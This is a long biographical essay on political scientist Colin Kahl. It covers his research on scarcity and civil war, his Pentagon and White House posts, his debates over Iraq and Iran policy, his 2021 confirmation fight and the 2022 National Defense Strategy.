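# Colin Kahl: his career from security scholar to Pentagon policy chief and Stanford

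## Training, research on civil war and first Pentagon posts, to 2011

Colin Kahl is an American political scientist who has moved between universities and the US government for most of the past two decades. He directs Stanford University's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies (FSI) and was the Pentagon's policy chief for the first half of Joe Biden's presidency. His early research was on civil war in poor countries. He later wrote about the conduct of American troops in Iraq, Iran's nuclear program and, most recently, artificial intelligence.

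| Dates | Post |
|---|---|
| By 2001 | Assistant professor of political science, University of Minnesota |
| From 2005, for over a year | Council on Foreign Relations fellow at the Pentagon |
| By early 2008 | Assistant professor, Security Studies Program, Georgetown University |
| February 2009 – December 2011 | Deputy assistant secretary of defense for the Middle East |
| 2012–2014 | Georgetown again |
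| October 2014 – January 2017 | Deputy assistant to President Obama and national security advisor to Vice President Biden |
| 2018–2021 | Senior fellow at FSI and co-director of its Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) |
| April 2021 – July 2023 | Under Secretary of Defense for Policy |
| From fall 2023 | Stanford; director of FSI since January 2026 |

Kahl's two Pentagon posts had similar titles but very different ranks. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy is the department's third-ranking civilian and the defense secretary's principal adviser on policy, and the post requires Senate confirmation. A deputy assistant secretary of defense ranks several levels lower, runs policy for one region or subject, and does not need Senate confirmation.

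Kahl took his BA at the University of Michigan in 1993 and his PhD at Columbia University in 2000, under Robert Jervis and Jack Snyder. Jervis had written the best-known account of the "security dilemma", which Kahl used in his thesis. He began his first teaching job, at Minnesota, shortly before the September 11, 2001, attacks. In *Beginning a New Chapter at the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies*, Kahl traces his interest in public service to those attacks. He was still at Minnesota in May 2006 and had moved to Georgetown, at the same rank, by early 2008.

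### Scarcity and civil war

The thesis grew into a book, *States, Scarcity, and Civil Strife in the Developing World*, which Princeton University Press published in 2006. (A Freeman Spogli Institute announcement dates it to 2000, the year of the thesis.) During the 1990s many scholars and officials came to believe that crowding and environmental damage helped cause civil wars. Kahl (2006) thought they might be right but that they had not explained how. If poverty and a sense of injustice were enough to cause rebellion, he pointed out, the world's poor would be fighting all the time. Rebellion is dangerous, and a rebel who wins shares the gains with everyone who stayed at home, so most people have good reason not to join.

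Kahl starts from "demographic and environmental stress," which combines rapid population growth, damage to renewable resources such as cropland and fresh water, and unequal access to those resources. An example shows why he treats them together. Ten farmers share forty hectares, and each needs one hectare to support a family. If the land is split evenly, each farmer has four hectares. If two farmers hold 60 percent of it, the other eight have two hectares each, which is still enough. But if the population grows by 3 percent a year, it doubles about every 23 years. The poor farmers in the unequal area then reach the one-hectare minimum after one doubling, while everyone in the equal area reaches it after two, in a little under fifty years. Soil erosion brings both dates forward.

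Kahl argued that this stress could lead to violence by two paths. In the first, state failure, hardship raises demands on the government for jobs, subsidies and relief while shrinking the farming and forestry that supply its revenue. The elite splits between those who profit from scarce land and those who lose out. The government can borrow, print money or buy loyalty, but each of these weakens it further. Jack Goldstone and Thomas Homer-Dixon, the leading scholars of this path, had treated a weak state mainly as an opportunity for groups with a grievance. Kahl added insecurity as a motive, applying the security dilemma, a concept from international relations, to groups within a country. When the state cannot protect people, each group arms for its own safety, its neighbors see this as a threat and arm as well, and groups that never wanted a war may end up in one.

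In the second path, state exploitation, leaders who fear losing power use disputes over land to incite their supporters to attack their rivals' supporters.

Whether a country goes down either path depends on two further conditions. "Groupness" is the degree to which people rely on one distinct ethnic, religious or class group for their security and livelihood. High groupness makes it easier to organize fighters because it helps overcome the temptation to stay at home. "Institutional inclusivity" is the degree to which a wide range of social groups can influence the government and restrain its leader. Inclusive institutions help groups cooperate when the state is weak and make it harder for a ruler to start violence for private ends. Kahl tested the first path on the communist insurgency in the Philippines and the second on ethnic clashes in Kenya. He also looked within both countries for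 times and places where the pressure was high but people did not fight, which earlier case studies had mostly failed to do.

He had analyzed the Kenyan case earlier, in an article for *International Security*. Kenya's first president, Jomo Kenyatta, had encouraged the landless to settle on former British farms in the Rift Valley. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tribal Clashes in Kenya Continue* describes how Kikuyu migrants arrived among the Kalenjin there as land ran short. By 1991 Kenyatta's successor, Daniel arap Moi, a Kalenjin, faced a campaign for multiparty elections, which he predicted would bring tribal violence. That October, bands of Kalenjin began attacking the farms of Luo, Luhya and Kikuyu families, groups that Moi's circle associated with the opposition. Human Rights Watch's *Divide and Rule* (1993) estimated that at least 1,500 people had died and found clear evidence that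 the government had helped provoke the attacks.

Kahl (1998), in *Population Growth, Environmental Degradation, and State-Sponsored Violence*, traced the clashes to the regime's determination to survive by exploiting scarcity. Population growth and land hunger created the grievance, and strong ethnic ties in the countryside drew people into the fighting. A narrow ruling circle could benefit politically while the rest of society suffered the harm.

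Later Kenyan elections were a rough test of Kahl's theory. He wrote a short commentary on Kenya after the disputed vote of December 2007 set off new attacks on Kikuyu in the west. The land problem had been just as real in 2002, when the election passed quietly, and he attributed the difference to politics, since in 2002 leaders accepted the process and outsiders watched it closely. That fits his claim that stress alone does not produce war. The 2007 violence fits the rest of his theory less well, because the anger was directed at the side in power, and Kahl now wrote of elites "across the political spectrum" where he had earlier written of rulers.

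In *Review of Colin Kahl, States, Scarcity, and Civil Strife*, Homer-Dixon (2006) praised the book highly and conceded that his own research team had been wrong to call environmental stress marginal in the Rwandan genocide. He said he was not a disinterested party, so his reservations may count for more than his praise. He expected readers to object that the book had only two main cases, but he was more concerned that Kahl had done no primary research. This matters for a theory about rulers' motives because the Kenyan case depends on what Moi's circle intended, and Kahl had to take that from other people's fieldwork.

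Goldstone (2002), in *Population and Security*, argued that environmental degradation is not a major cause of ethnic or revolutionary wars, because misery seldom turns elites against the government. The state exploitation argument partly escapes this objection because it requires only a frightened ruler. But if land had been plentiful, such a ruler might have exploited some other grievance, and two cases are too few to show how much scarcity contributed. The Wilson Center's *Population Growth, Environmental Degradation, and State-Sponsored Violence* records that Kahl accepted, at a seminar on the Kenyan research, that stress is neither necessary nor sufficient for war.

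### Civilian deaths in Iraq

In 2005, under President George W. Bush, Kahl joined the Pentagon's Stability Operations Office on a Council on Foreign Relations fellowship and studied how American counterinsurgency in Iraq was changing. This work led to a second article for *International Security*, *In the Crossfire or the Crosshairs?* (Kahl, 2007), in which he asked whether American forces in Iraq regularly broke the norm of noncombatant immunity. That norm forbids soldiers to target civilians or harm them disproportionately.

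His answer relied on death counts. *Kahl on Casualties* (2007), a blog post, reprints the relevant pages. Iraq Body Count, a group that tallies deaths from media reports, counted up to 54,303 civilians killed between May 2003 and the end of 2006. It attributed at most 4,399 of those deaths to American forces or crossfire. Kahl thought this too low because it included only 87 deaths at checkpoints and around convoys. Using military figures, he raised it to 5,429, or 10 percent of the total. From a larger Brookings Institution estimate of 76,552 deaths, he derived 8,685. That equals 10 percent of the Brookings total plus 1,030, the same checkpoint adjustment that had already raised the share to 10 percent. He seems to have counted the adjustment twice, though the error works against his own thesis.

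He then compared Iraq with older wars, in a passage quoted at length in *Civilian Casualties and U.S. Conduct in Iraq* (2007). American bombing and shelling killed at least 177,480 civilians in South Vietnam. Adjusted for population and length of war, the toll from American action and crossfire in Iraq was between a thirtieth and a seventeenth of that. Kahl concluded that the troops had respected the norm better than most people believed, and had improved as the war went on. He credited the military's organizational culture since Vietnam, which he described as an "annihilation-restraint paradox", meaning a commitment to using overwhelming force lawfully. He thought this tension also partly explained the violations, and why civilian deaths were still probably higher than necessary.

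In Vietnam, the Philippine war of 1899–1902 and Russia's wars in Chechnya, soldiers often targeted civilians. A much lower toll in Iraq is good evidence that American policy there was different, but weaker evidence that troops took proper care in a given raid or at a given checkpoint. Dividing deaths by population and time also does not account for how much fighting there was, and an army that fights fewer large battles will kill fewer bystanders regardless of its culture.

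The death counts were disputed. A household survey in *The Lancet* had estimated 601,000 violent deaths since the invasion, including combatants. A tenth of that would be about 60,000, roughly seven times Kahl's higher figure. He set the survey aside because it conflicted with morgue records and with a UN-funded survey of 21,688 households, whose estimate for the first year of the war was close to Iraq Body Count's. These are decent reasons, but his main finding still rests on media-based counts that he believed were incomplete, and reporters were least able to check the share of deaths attributed to American forces.

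### Conditional engagement

By 2008 Kahl was also a fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and had turned from studying how the troops behaved to studying what their presence could achieve. Violence in Iraq had fallen sharply since the "surge" of American troops in 2007, but the country's Shiite, Sunni and Kurdish leaders had settled few of their disputes. In *The Case for Conditional Engagement in Iraq*, Kahl and Brimley (2008) proposed tying continued American support for the Iraqi government to its progress on political compromise.

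Their first premise was that military progress had leveled off and further gains had to come from politics. The second was that the Bush administration's open-ended support gave Iraqi leaders no reason to take political risks. The administration assumed these leaders wanted to compromise and only needed time. They thought an unconditional withdrawal would also give Iraqi leaders no reason to take risks, since nothing those leaders did would alter it, and would remove troops who were helping to prevent a return to civil war.

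Kahl and Brimley's argument depended most on their claim that Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki's government, the largest Shiite party and many Sunni sheikhs wanted American help to continue. Even the followers of the anti-American cleric Muqtada al-Sadr, they argued, wanted a date for departure more than an immediate exit. If so, Washington could attach conditions to its help. They proposed that it set out a broad framework for withdrawal and offer to leave a residual force if the factions compromised on oil, federalism, provincial elections and places for Sunni volunteers in the army and police. The promise to stay and the threat to leave both had to be credible, so a president had to be willing to pull out some or all of the troops, diplomats and money. One advantage of the plan was that Washington would not have to guess Iraqi leaders' intentions, because the plan would reward those who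 wanted to compromise and put pressure on those who did not.

In June Kahl, Brimley and Michèle Flournoy, a co-founder of CNAS, expanded the idea into a CNAS report, *Shaping the Iraq Inheritance* (2008), which called for starting a phased, negotiated redeployment. The think tank had taken a different position a year earlier, when it wanted an announced timeline that both governments would have strong reasons to keep (CNAS, 2007). The new report also had a political audience, as The Washington Times (2008) identified Kahl as chief coordinator of the Obama campaign's working group on Iraq.

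Advocates of a faster exit thought Kahl had misread the Iraqis. Steven Simon, a former White House official, had argued in *Foreign Affairs* for leaving without conditions because, he said, American deals with Sunni tribes were undermining the Iraqi state. Kahl and Odom (2008) replied separately in *When to Leave Iraq*. William Odom, a retired general, sided with Simon, while Kahl offered residual support "if and only if" Baghdad moved toward genuine reconciliation. Katulis attacked the proposal itself in *Conditional Engagement*, a critique for the Center for American Progress Action Fund. He argued that the proposal's conditions, "accommodation" and "sustainable security", were too vague for anyone to say when Iraq had met them, and that Maliki was growing more independent and needed American support less than the plan assumed. He also argued that Washington could make the threat to leave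 only once, since if leaving risked genocide and regional war, as the report said, carrying out the threat would bring on the dangers that were the reason for staying.

Biddle, O'Hanlon and Pollack (2008), in *Standing Down as Iraq Stands Up*, argued for patience. In their view, reconciliation required every faction to take a risk at once, and any one of them could wreck it by holding out. Small steps would keep that risk bearable. A deadline would force a single large bargain among factions that distrusted one another, and frightened factions would more likely prepare for war than sign. The three wanted only modest troop cuts until after the national elections due in late 2009, with perhaps half the troops gone by some time in 2011. But they also faulted Washington for refusing to put conditions on its help, and wanted to attach them to economic and military aid. Their disagreement with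 Kahl was fairly narrow, over whether the troop presence should also be conditional.

### The Middle East post, 2009–2011

Kahl became deputy assistant secretary of defense for the Middle East in February 2009, working for Defense Secretary Robert Gates, whom Obama had kept on from the Bush administration. Flournoy became under secretary of defense for policy, the post Kahl would later hold. The two had proposed conditional engagement and now had a hand in Iraq policy, but the United States had lost most of the leverage their approach relied on. In November 2008 Bush's government and Maliki's had signed an agreement that required all American forces to leave by the end of 2011, whatever Iraq's politicians did. The United States could no longer promise to stay beyond that date without Iraq's consent.

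The month Kahl started, Obama announced that the combat mission would end in August 2010 and that up to 50,000 troops would remain until the withdrawal deadline. In 2011 the two governments discussed keeping several thousand as trainers. Washington insisted that Iraq's parliament guarantee them immunity from Iraqi courts, but Iraqi party leaders were willing to accept trainers only without it. Obama announced a full withdrawal in October, and the last troops left on December 18. Critics have since said that he wanted to leave and bargained half-heartedly, while his defenders say that no Iraqi parliament would have approved the immunity.

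Little of this can be traced to Kahl personally, so the evidence doesn't support crediting or blaming him for the outcome. Iraq fell within his region, and as a deputy assistant secretary he would have prepared and argued options for others to decide on. Kahl's account of his career lists Iraq among the problems he worked on, and his official CISAC biography, *Colin H. Kahl*, records a Pentagon medal for public service in July 2011. Neither mentions a position he took in the troop talks.

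His theory of leverage is easier to judge, and it did poorly on the question of troops. Iraqi leaders let the Americans leave rather than accept the domestic political consequences of keeping them, much as Katulis had suggested they might. The day after the last convoy left, Maliki's government issued an arrest warrant for the country's Sunni vice president, Tariq al-Hashimi. That is consistent with Kahl's view that the American presence had been a restraint, though it does not show that a few thousand trainers would have had the same effect. Conditional engagement was never properly tested either, because the fixed withdrawal date removed the choice it was meant to offer.

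It came closer to one in 2014, after the Islamic State seized Mosul and Baghdad badly needed help. The Obama administration sent advisers at once but held back a broad air campaign while Iraq's parties formed a new government, and in August Maliki gave way to Haider al-Abadi. Iran and Iraq's senior Shiite clergy had also turned against Maliki, so American pressure was only one cause. American forces stayed to help the Iraqis fight the Islamic State as advisers, and the Quincy Institute's *Normalizing U.S.–Iraq Relations* later proposed taking another five years to bring them home. The bargain Kahl described seems to have worked best when Iraqi leaders feared collapse, as they did in 2014 but not in 2011.

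## Iran, the Vice President's office and the 2021 confirmation fight

When Kahl returned to Georgetown after leaving the Pentagon in December 2011, people in Washington were arguing about whether to bomb Iran. The country was enriching uranium at Natanz and had built a second plant inside a mountain near Qom. The United States had roughly three ways to respond. It could launch a preventive strike, an attack on a threat that was not yet imminent. It could choose containment, living with an Iranian bomb and deterring its use. Or it could negotiate a deal that eased sanctions if Iran accepted inspections and limited, rather than ended, its enrichment.

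### The 2012 argument over a strike

Matthew Kroenig (2012) argued for a strike on Iran in *Time to Attack Iran*, published in *Foreign Affairs*. He had worked on Iran policy at the Pentagon until July 2011, while Kahl ran its Middle East office. Kroenig accepted that a nuclear-armed Iran would not start a suicidal war. But he thought it would use the bomb to protect its proxies, push Saudi Arabia to seek its own, and force Washington to keep large forces in the region for decades. He also thought a crisis between Iran and Israel could escalate to a nuclear exchange. He considered a carefully managed raid the "least bad option". Kahl (2012) replied in the next issue with *Not Time to Attack Iran*.

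Kahl and Kroenig disagreed first about how close Iran was to a nuclear weapon. Kroenig relied on an outside estimate that Iran could produce one within six months of deciding to. Kahl answered that there was no hard evidence that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had decided, and that six months was the time needed to enrich the uranium, not to build a bomb. A senior American general had told the Senate that a testable device would take at least a year, and a deliverable weapon considerably longer. Iran would also have to enrich the uranium at plants that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected, so other governments would have warning. Kahl expected Iran's leaders to wait until they could enrich much faster or in secret. His argument was good in 2012, but it depended on Iran's centrifuges staying slow and inspectors staying in place, and neither was certain.

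Kroenig thought Washington could limit escalation by announcing that it did not seek to overthrow Iran's government, naming the forms of retaliation it would punish severely, such as closing the Strait of Hormuz, and absorbing anything milder. He expected Iran to save its worst responses for a threat to the regime's survival. Kahl thought Iran's leaders had tied their legitimacy so closely to the nuclear program that they would see an attack on it as an attack on themselves. He also saw reasons for both sides to shoot early. Iran might fire its missiles before it lost them, and if it moved mines or boats near the strait, even defensively, American commanders would feel pressure to hit them first. Rockets from Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, could bring in Israel, and missiles landing in the Gulf could bring in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

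Kahl also pointed out that Kroenig thought Iran's leaders too prone to miscalculate to be trusted with a bomb, yet expected them to respect American red lines while under bombardment. *The Flawed Logic of Striking Iran*, another reply to Kroenig, made the same criticism. Kahl's own position was also inconsistent, though less so. He expected these leaders to misread a limited strike and overreact, but thought the forces already in the Gulf, with modest additions, could probably deter them if they got a bomb. He could reply that a government under attack behaves differently from one being deterred, but Kroenig could make a similar argument.

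Kroenig estimated that a raid would set the program back by a few years to a decade, and might end it for good, since neither Iraq nor Syria had rebuilt after losing their facilities. Kahl pointed out that Iraq had secretly restarted its program after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. Ending it took the Gulf War and another decade of sanctions and inspections. Iran's program was larger and more spread out, and bombs could not destroy its scientists' knowledge.

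Kahl predicted that after a strike the Iranian public would rally to the hard-liners, who would have a better argument for a deterrent, and that Iran might expel the inspectors and rebuild unseen. The United States would then have to contain Iran anyway, so a strike would be "a prelude to containment, not a substitute for it". Kroenig had anticipated the point about hard-liners, arguing that they already controlled the country and that an attack might eventually give dissidents an opening.

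Kahl favored a negotiated limit backed by sanctions and a credible threat of force. He thought containment was feasible but very risky, and clearly worse than prevention. He would accept force only when other options had run out and the threat was imminent. *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Iran?* (Tracy, 2012) reports that when the two men debated in New York that March, a heckler shouted that both were for an attack, "now or later". That was a little unfair, but Kahl did agree that steps such as enriching to weapons grade or expelling inspectors would force a decision about war.

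He held to this position through the year. In his congressional testimony, *Iran, Hezbollah and the Threat to the Homeland* (2012), Kahl said the "now-or-never moment" had not come. In May, he and Jamie Fly agreed in *Iran Policy Options* (2012) that the United States should aim to prevent an Iranian bomb and that Israel should not attack that year. Fly had served under George W. Bush, so the agreement crossed party lines. In June, Kahl, Melissa Dalton and Matthew Irvine published a longer report against an Israeli strike, summarized in CNAS's *New Report Finds an Israeli Attack on Iran to be a Comprehensively Bad Idea* (2012).

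### The White House and the nuclear deal

Kahl became national security advisor to Vice President Biden in October 2014, though some biographies give August. He sat on the Deputies Committee, where officials just below cabinet rank prepare decisions for the president. He worked on issues around the world, including China, Ukraine, North Korea, Ebola and cyberattacks. He traveled around Europe with Biden to argue against Nord Stream 2, a gas pipeline from Russia to Germany, and supported a ten-year, $38 billion military aid agreement with Israel.

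Talks with Iran were already well advanced when Kahl arrived. Secretary of State John Kerry and Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz led the final negotiations, while Kahl advised from the White House and defended the result in public. The July 2015 deal capped Iran's uranium enrichment at 3.67 percent, far below the 90 percent needed for weapons, and its stockpile of low-enriched uranium at 300 kilograms, both for fifteen years. Iran also agreed to cut its operating centrifuges to about 5,000 for ten years and to accept closer inspection. These limits lengthened Iran's breakout time, the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year.

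Kahl later made his fullest case for the deal at the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Consider the Nomination of Dr. Colin H. Kahl* (2021). He argued that a nuclear-armed Iran would be far more dangerous in everything else it did, so the United States should deal with the nuclear program first. About a dozen IAEA reports had found Iran in compliance before President Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018. The inspections would also have helped the Pentagon if diplomacy failed, he said, because "if you do not know where something is, it is hard to target it."

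His critics' best argument was that parts of the Iran nuclear deal would expire. Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat, questioned Kahl about the parts that would not, including Iran's promise never to acquire a nuclear weapon. But Iran had already made much the same promise in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the critics were worried about its capacity to break it. Obama had said in 2015 that Iran's breakout time could fall almost to zero after about thirteen years. Kahl answered that the deal would allow time to negotiate a "stronger and longer" one. The Biden administration never secured that agreement or a return to the original.

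Republicans also objected that the deal had given Iran more than $100 billion in sanctions relief and that some of it had paid for attacks on Americans. Kahl had predicted that most of the money would go to "butter", meaning domestic spending, and cited 2017 testimony from the Defense Intelligence Agency that most of it had. He conceded that some could have reached Iran's proxies. Citing a Trump administration estimate, he said the proxies cost Iran only $2 billion to $3 billion a year, so sanctions were unlikely to cut off their funding. That estimate also supports his critics' argument, because 3 percent of $100 billion would cover the proxies for a year.

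The third complaint was about missiles. Senator Deb Fischer asked how a nuclear program could be "in a box" if the restrictions on missile technology lapsed after eight years. Kahl said he opposed lifting missile sanctions and wanted to use a restored deal as the first step toward missile talks. Putting the nuclear deal first made sense if the nuclear danger was the most urgent, but it meant giving up some pressure on Iran before the missile talks began.

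In May 2018, the month Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal, The Observer of London reported that Trump aides had hired an Israeli private intelligence firm to look for damaging material on Kahl and Ben Rhodes, another Obama aide who had promoted the deal. The New Yorker identified the firm as Black Cube, but one of the magazine's sources said the client was a private company with a commercial interest in Iran sanctions. Black Cube denied any link to the Trump administration.

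### The confirmation, March–April 2021

By 2021 Kahl was at Stanford, and Biden, now president, nominated him as under secretary of defense for policy. Each party held fifty seats in the Senate, so Kahl could win confirmation without Republican votes if every Democrat supported him.

At the hearing on March 4, Senator Tom Cotton read out Kahl's warnings about Trump's Iran policy. In 2018, Kahl had written that war would be all that was left once Trump quit the deal. In January 2020, after an American strike killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani, he wrote that Trump had started a war. Cotton concluded that Kahl's judgments on war and peace were "almost always wrong". Kahl replied that he had feared escalation and that it had come close, since Iran's retaliation for Soleimani left dozens of American troops with brain injuries. That is a fair defense of his fear, but not of his post announcing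 a war that did not follow. His narrower prediction, that Trump's "maximum pressure" campaign of sanctions would lead Iran to speed up its nuclear work and attack more often in the region, had proved correct.

Senator Josh Hawley asked whether Kahl saw Israel as a "valued partner". Kahl had helped write a 2012 Democratic platform that left out recognition of Jerusalem as Israel's capital, and had opposed moving the American embassy there. News reports also linked him to a 2016 UN resolution critical of Israel. Kahl said the platform had followed official policy at the time and that he had "zero involvement" in the resolution. He said he would not move the embassy back, and conceded that, contrary to his warning, the move had not hurt Israel's relations with Arab states. His record also included a 2009 memo that revived a stalled proposal for American funding of Iron Dome, Israel's defense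 against rockets.

His tweets did him the most damage. In 2019 he had called the Republicans "the party of ethnic cleansing" over Trump's policy in Syria, and when John Bolton was in line to become national security adviser he had written that "we are all going to die". Kahl told Cotton that his language had been "sometimes disrespectful, and for that I apologize." Kaine called the fight over the nomination a proxy war about the Iran deal. Senator Dan Sullivan disagreed, reminding Democrats that less than a year before they had opposed Anthony Tata, Trump's nominee for the same job, over inflammatory comments. In his defense, Kahl said nobody had found him partisan in office, including when he served under two Republican defense secretaries.

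Cotton also pressed him on replacing the country's aging land-based nuclear missiles. Kahl supported keeping missiles on land, at sea and on bombers, and opposed a pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. He would not promise full funding for the new missile without a classified briefing, and Cotton interpreted that answer as a no.

The committee split 13–13 on March 24. The Washington Times (2021) reported that the tie had advanced the nomination, but the full Senate still had to vote to move it out of committee.

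On March 19, Senator Bill Hagerty asked the committee whether Kahl had disclosed classified information on Twitter, according to the Office of Senator Bill Hagerty (2021). In the posts, written in early 2017, soon after he left the White House, Kahl passed on what he was hearing about Trump's National Security Council. One began "hearing NSC shakeup underway", and in another he wrote that Trump was not absorbing his briefing papers before calls with foreign leaders. On April 13, Hagerty, Cotton and sixteen other Republican senators asked the FBI to investigate. They accused Kahl of soliciting such information from officials as well as disclosing it, Jewish Insider (2021) reported. Their letter alleged a "growing record of apparent mishandling of classified information", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Top Armed Services Republican Wants FBI Petagon Pick Probe*.

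Kahl replied in writing that he had been discussing published reports and that his tweets "do not contain any information I knew to be classified", according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Biden Pentagon Pick Colin Kahl Denies Leaking Classified Information on Social Media*. He named The Washington Post as a source, Fox News reported. His denial covered only what he knew, and information can remain classified after a newspaper publishes it. A Washington Times opinion columnist noted that the National Security Council had the authority to decide what was classified, but found it hard to believe that this material was not. No ruling from the council became public. Two years later, after a report accused Kahl of a separate leak about a Chinese spy balloon, Hagerty and four colleagues were still asking the FBI for an update on their request to investigate, according to the Office of Senator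 Bill Hagerty's *Hagerty and Colleagues ask FBI for Update on Request to Investigate* (2023). The FBI has announced no finding against Kahl.

On April 21 the Senate split 50–50 on whether to take the nomination out of committee, and Vice President Kamala Harris broke the tie in Kahl's favor (Senate Democrats, *Wrap Up for Wednesday, April 21, 2021*). The Senate confirmed him on April 27 by 49 votes to 45, according to the Congressional Record's *Vote on Kahl Nomination* (2021). One news report gives the count as 49–44, probably from the vote to end debate earlier that day, which the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2021) lists separately. Five Republicans and one Democrat missed the final vote. If everyone had been present, Harris would probably have had to break a second tie. No Republican voted for him, and Senator James Inhofe said he could not recall another top Pentagon nominee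 in forty years who had won no votes from the other party, according to The Hill's *Senate confirms Pentagon policy chief criticized by Republicans for tweets*.

### Breakout time and the 2026 war

On February 28, 2023, a Republican congressman asked Kahl how far Iran's nuclear program had advanced since Trump left the deal. Kahl said that in 2018 Iran would have needed about 12 months to produce one bomb's worth of material, and that it now needed "about 12 days", Good Morning America reported. He specified material rather than a finished weapon, the distinction he had accused Kroenig of blurring. The comparison is good evidence that the deal's limits worked while they lasted. It is weaker evidence of who was to blame for the change, because Iran first enriched to 60 percent in April 2021, when Biden was in office and trying to revive the deal.

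The United States tried something like Kroenig's raid in June 2025, when it joined a twelve-day Israeli campaign and bombed Natanz, Isfahan and the plant near Qom. Iran responded by firing missiles at a US base in Qatar, after giving warning, and a ceasefire followed almost immediately. This was much closer to the limited exchange Kroenig had described than to the war Kahl had feared. But Israel had already badly weakened Iran and Hezbollah, so the strikes did not quite test what would have happened in 2012.

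A far larger war began on February 28, 2026, when American and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei and many other senior leaders. Kahl discussed it on March 4 in a Stanford panel that the Freeman Spogli Institute published as *Three Perspectives on What Is Happening in Iran* (2026). He called the operation extraordinarily impressive militarily, but said neither government had explained how it should end. Iran's strategy was to hurt as many countries as it could for as long as it could, and it had already hit targets in seven. Its drones cost about $35,000 each, while the missiles used to shoot them down cost roughly $2 million each. The United States made only about 600 Patriot interceptors a year, so Kahl expected a shortage that would weaken its position with China and Russia for two or three years.

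He also said the military was using Anthropic's AI model Claude in a system that helps analysts find targets. He described it as a decision aid, not an autonomous weapon, and thought the Pentagon's plan to remove it after a dispute with the company was a step backward or sideways.

The spread of the fighting fits Kahl's 2012 warning about escalation, but it does not refute Kroenig, who expected Iran to show restraint only if its leaders believed they would survive. This war began by killing them. The two campaigns together are stronger evidence for Kahl's view that a raid would only buy time. They were less than nine months apart, and on March 4 Kahl said that some 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent had survived the first, probably in tunnels under Isfahan. If enriched further, it would be enough for ten or eleven bombs. But Abbas Milani, an Iran scholar on the same panel, reported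 joy in the streets at Khamenei's death, which is hard to reconcile with Kahl's prediction that Iranians would rally around the hard-liners.

After five days of war, no one could know whether American forces would have to stay to contain what was left of the regime, as Kahl had warned in 2012 and now feared again, or whether Iran would conclude that only a bomb could prevent another attack. Ori Rabinowitz, the panel's Israeli security expert, noted that Khamenei had brought Iran to the threshold of a weapon but, as far as anyone knew, had never ordered one. Kahl had argued for waiting in 2012 partly because Khamenei had not given that order. The decision now belonged to whoever succeeded Khamenei.

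## Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, 2021–2023

Kahl took over the Pentagon's policy office on April 28, 2021, the day after the Senate confirmed him. The office drafts the department's strategy, manages its relations with foreign militaries and prepares the defense secretary, then Lloyd Austin, for decisions on war, arms transfers and nuclear weapons. Kahl also represented the department on the Deputies Committee, where he had sat as Biden's adviser under Obama. Austin and Biden made the final decisions, so Kahl's private recommendations are usually less clear than the policies he defended in public.

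### Afghanistan

Biden announced the withdrawal from Afghanistan two weeks before Kahl started. The Taliban entered Kabul on August 15, and the last American troops flew out on August 30. On August 26 a bomber from ISIS-K, the Islamic State's Afghan branch, killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport. Three days later an American drone crew, believing it had found another bomber, killed ten civilians, seven of them children. In October Kahl spoke with the head of the aid group that had employed one of the victims and offered the families payments.

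On October 26 Kahl told the Senate Armed Services Committee that ISIS-K might be able to launch attacks abroad from Afghanistan in six to twelve months, and al-Qaeda in one to two years. Intelligence agencies thought that both groups wanted to strike the United States but that neither yet could.

For ISIS-K, that meant between April and October 2022. The group claimed small rocket attacks on Uzbekistan and Tajikistan that spring, but not the kind of attack the senators had in mind. In March 2023, the top American commander for the region said ISIS-K could attack Western interests abroad in as little as six months, so the estimate had barely changed in a year and a half. The large attacks came in 2024, when ISIS-K killed more than 90 people in Kerman, Iran, in January and about 145 at a Moscow concert hall in March. Kahl had estimated the group's capability, which is hard to check from outside,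 and had not predicted an attack by any date. He was right about which group to worry about most, though the dates he gave look early.

Al-Qaeda has carried out no comparable attack from Afghanistan. An American drone killed its leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, in Kabul in July 2022. Kahl cited the strike as an example of counterterrorism from outside the country, but it also showed that Zawahiri had been living in the Taliban's capital.

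### The 2022 National Defense Strategy

Kahl oversaw the writing of the strategy, according to CISAC. Mara Karlin, the assistant secretary for strategy, led the work and reported to him. Congress received a classified version in spring 2022, and the public version came out that October with reviews of nuclear policy and missile defense. Kahl told the Defense Writers Group (2022), a forum for reporters, that a nuclear review written on its own tends to answer every question about deterrence with nuclear weapons. He said that including it in the wider strategy would help give those weapons their proper role.

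The Department of Defense's *2022 National Defense Strategy* names China as the "pacing challenge", the rival against which the Pentagon measures its progress, because China wants to reshape the international order and increasingly has the economic, diplomatic, military and technological power to do so. China has also modernized nearly every part of its military, with a focus on offsetting American advantages. The strategy calls Russia an "acute threat", a term Kahl said his team chose to mean both immediate and sharp. Russia could do great damage, but he did not think it could remake the global order. The strategy therefore puts China in the Indo-Pacific ahead of Russia in Europe, and accepts "measured risk" from North Korea, Iran and terrorist groups.

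Kahl credited Jim Mattis, Trump's first defense secretary, with shifting the Pentagon's focus from terrorism to rival powers in the 2018 strategy. But he thought that document too often lumped China and Russia together. The new strategy also gave more weight to resilience, including against climate change. Kahl pointed out that the National Guard had spent 5,000 person-days fighting wildfires five years earlier and more than 175,000 in the past year.

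Integrated deterrence was the strategy's central idea. A government deciding whether to attack compares what it expects to gain by attacking with what it expects if it holds back. The strategy lists three ways to affect that comparison:

- Denial makes the attack less likely to succeed, for example by placing forces where they can stop a quick seizure of territory.
- Resilience makes it less rewarding. If the United States has many satellites, an enemy gains little by destroying a few at the start of a war.
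- Cost imposition makes it more expensive, through anything from nuclear retaliation to sanctions and export controls.

"Integrated" means combining these across regions, types of warfare, government agencies and allies. According to the strategy, deterrence also depends on how a rival expects the status quo to develop if the rival does not use force. This is one reason Kahl repeatedly said that Washington opposed both a unilateral move toward independence by Taiwan and a forcible takeover by China.

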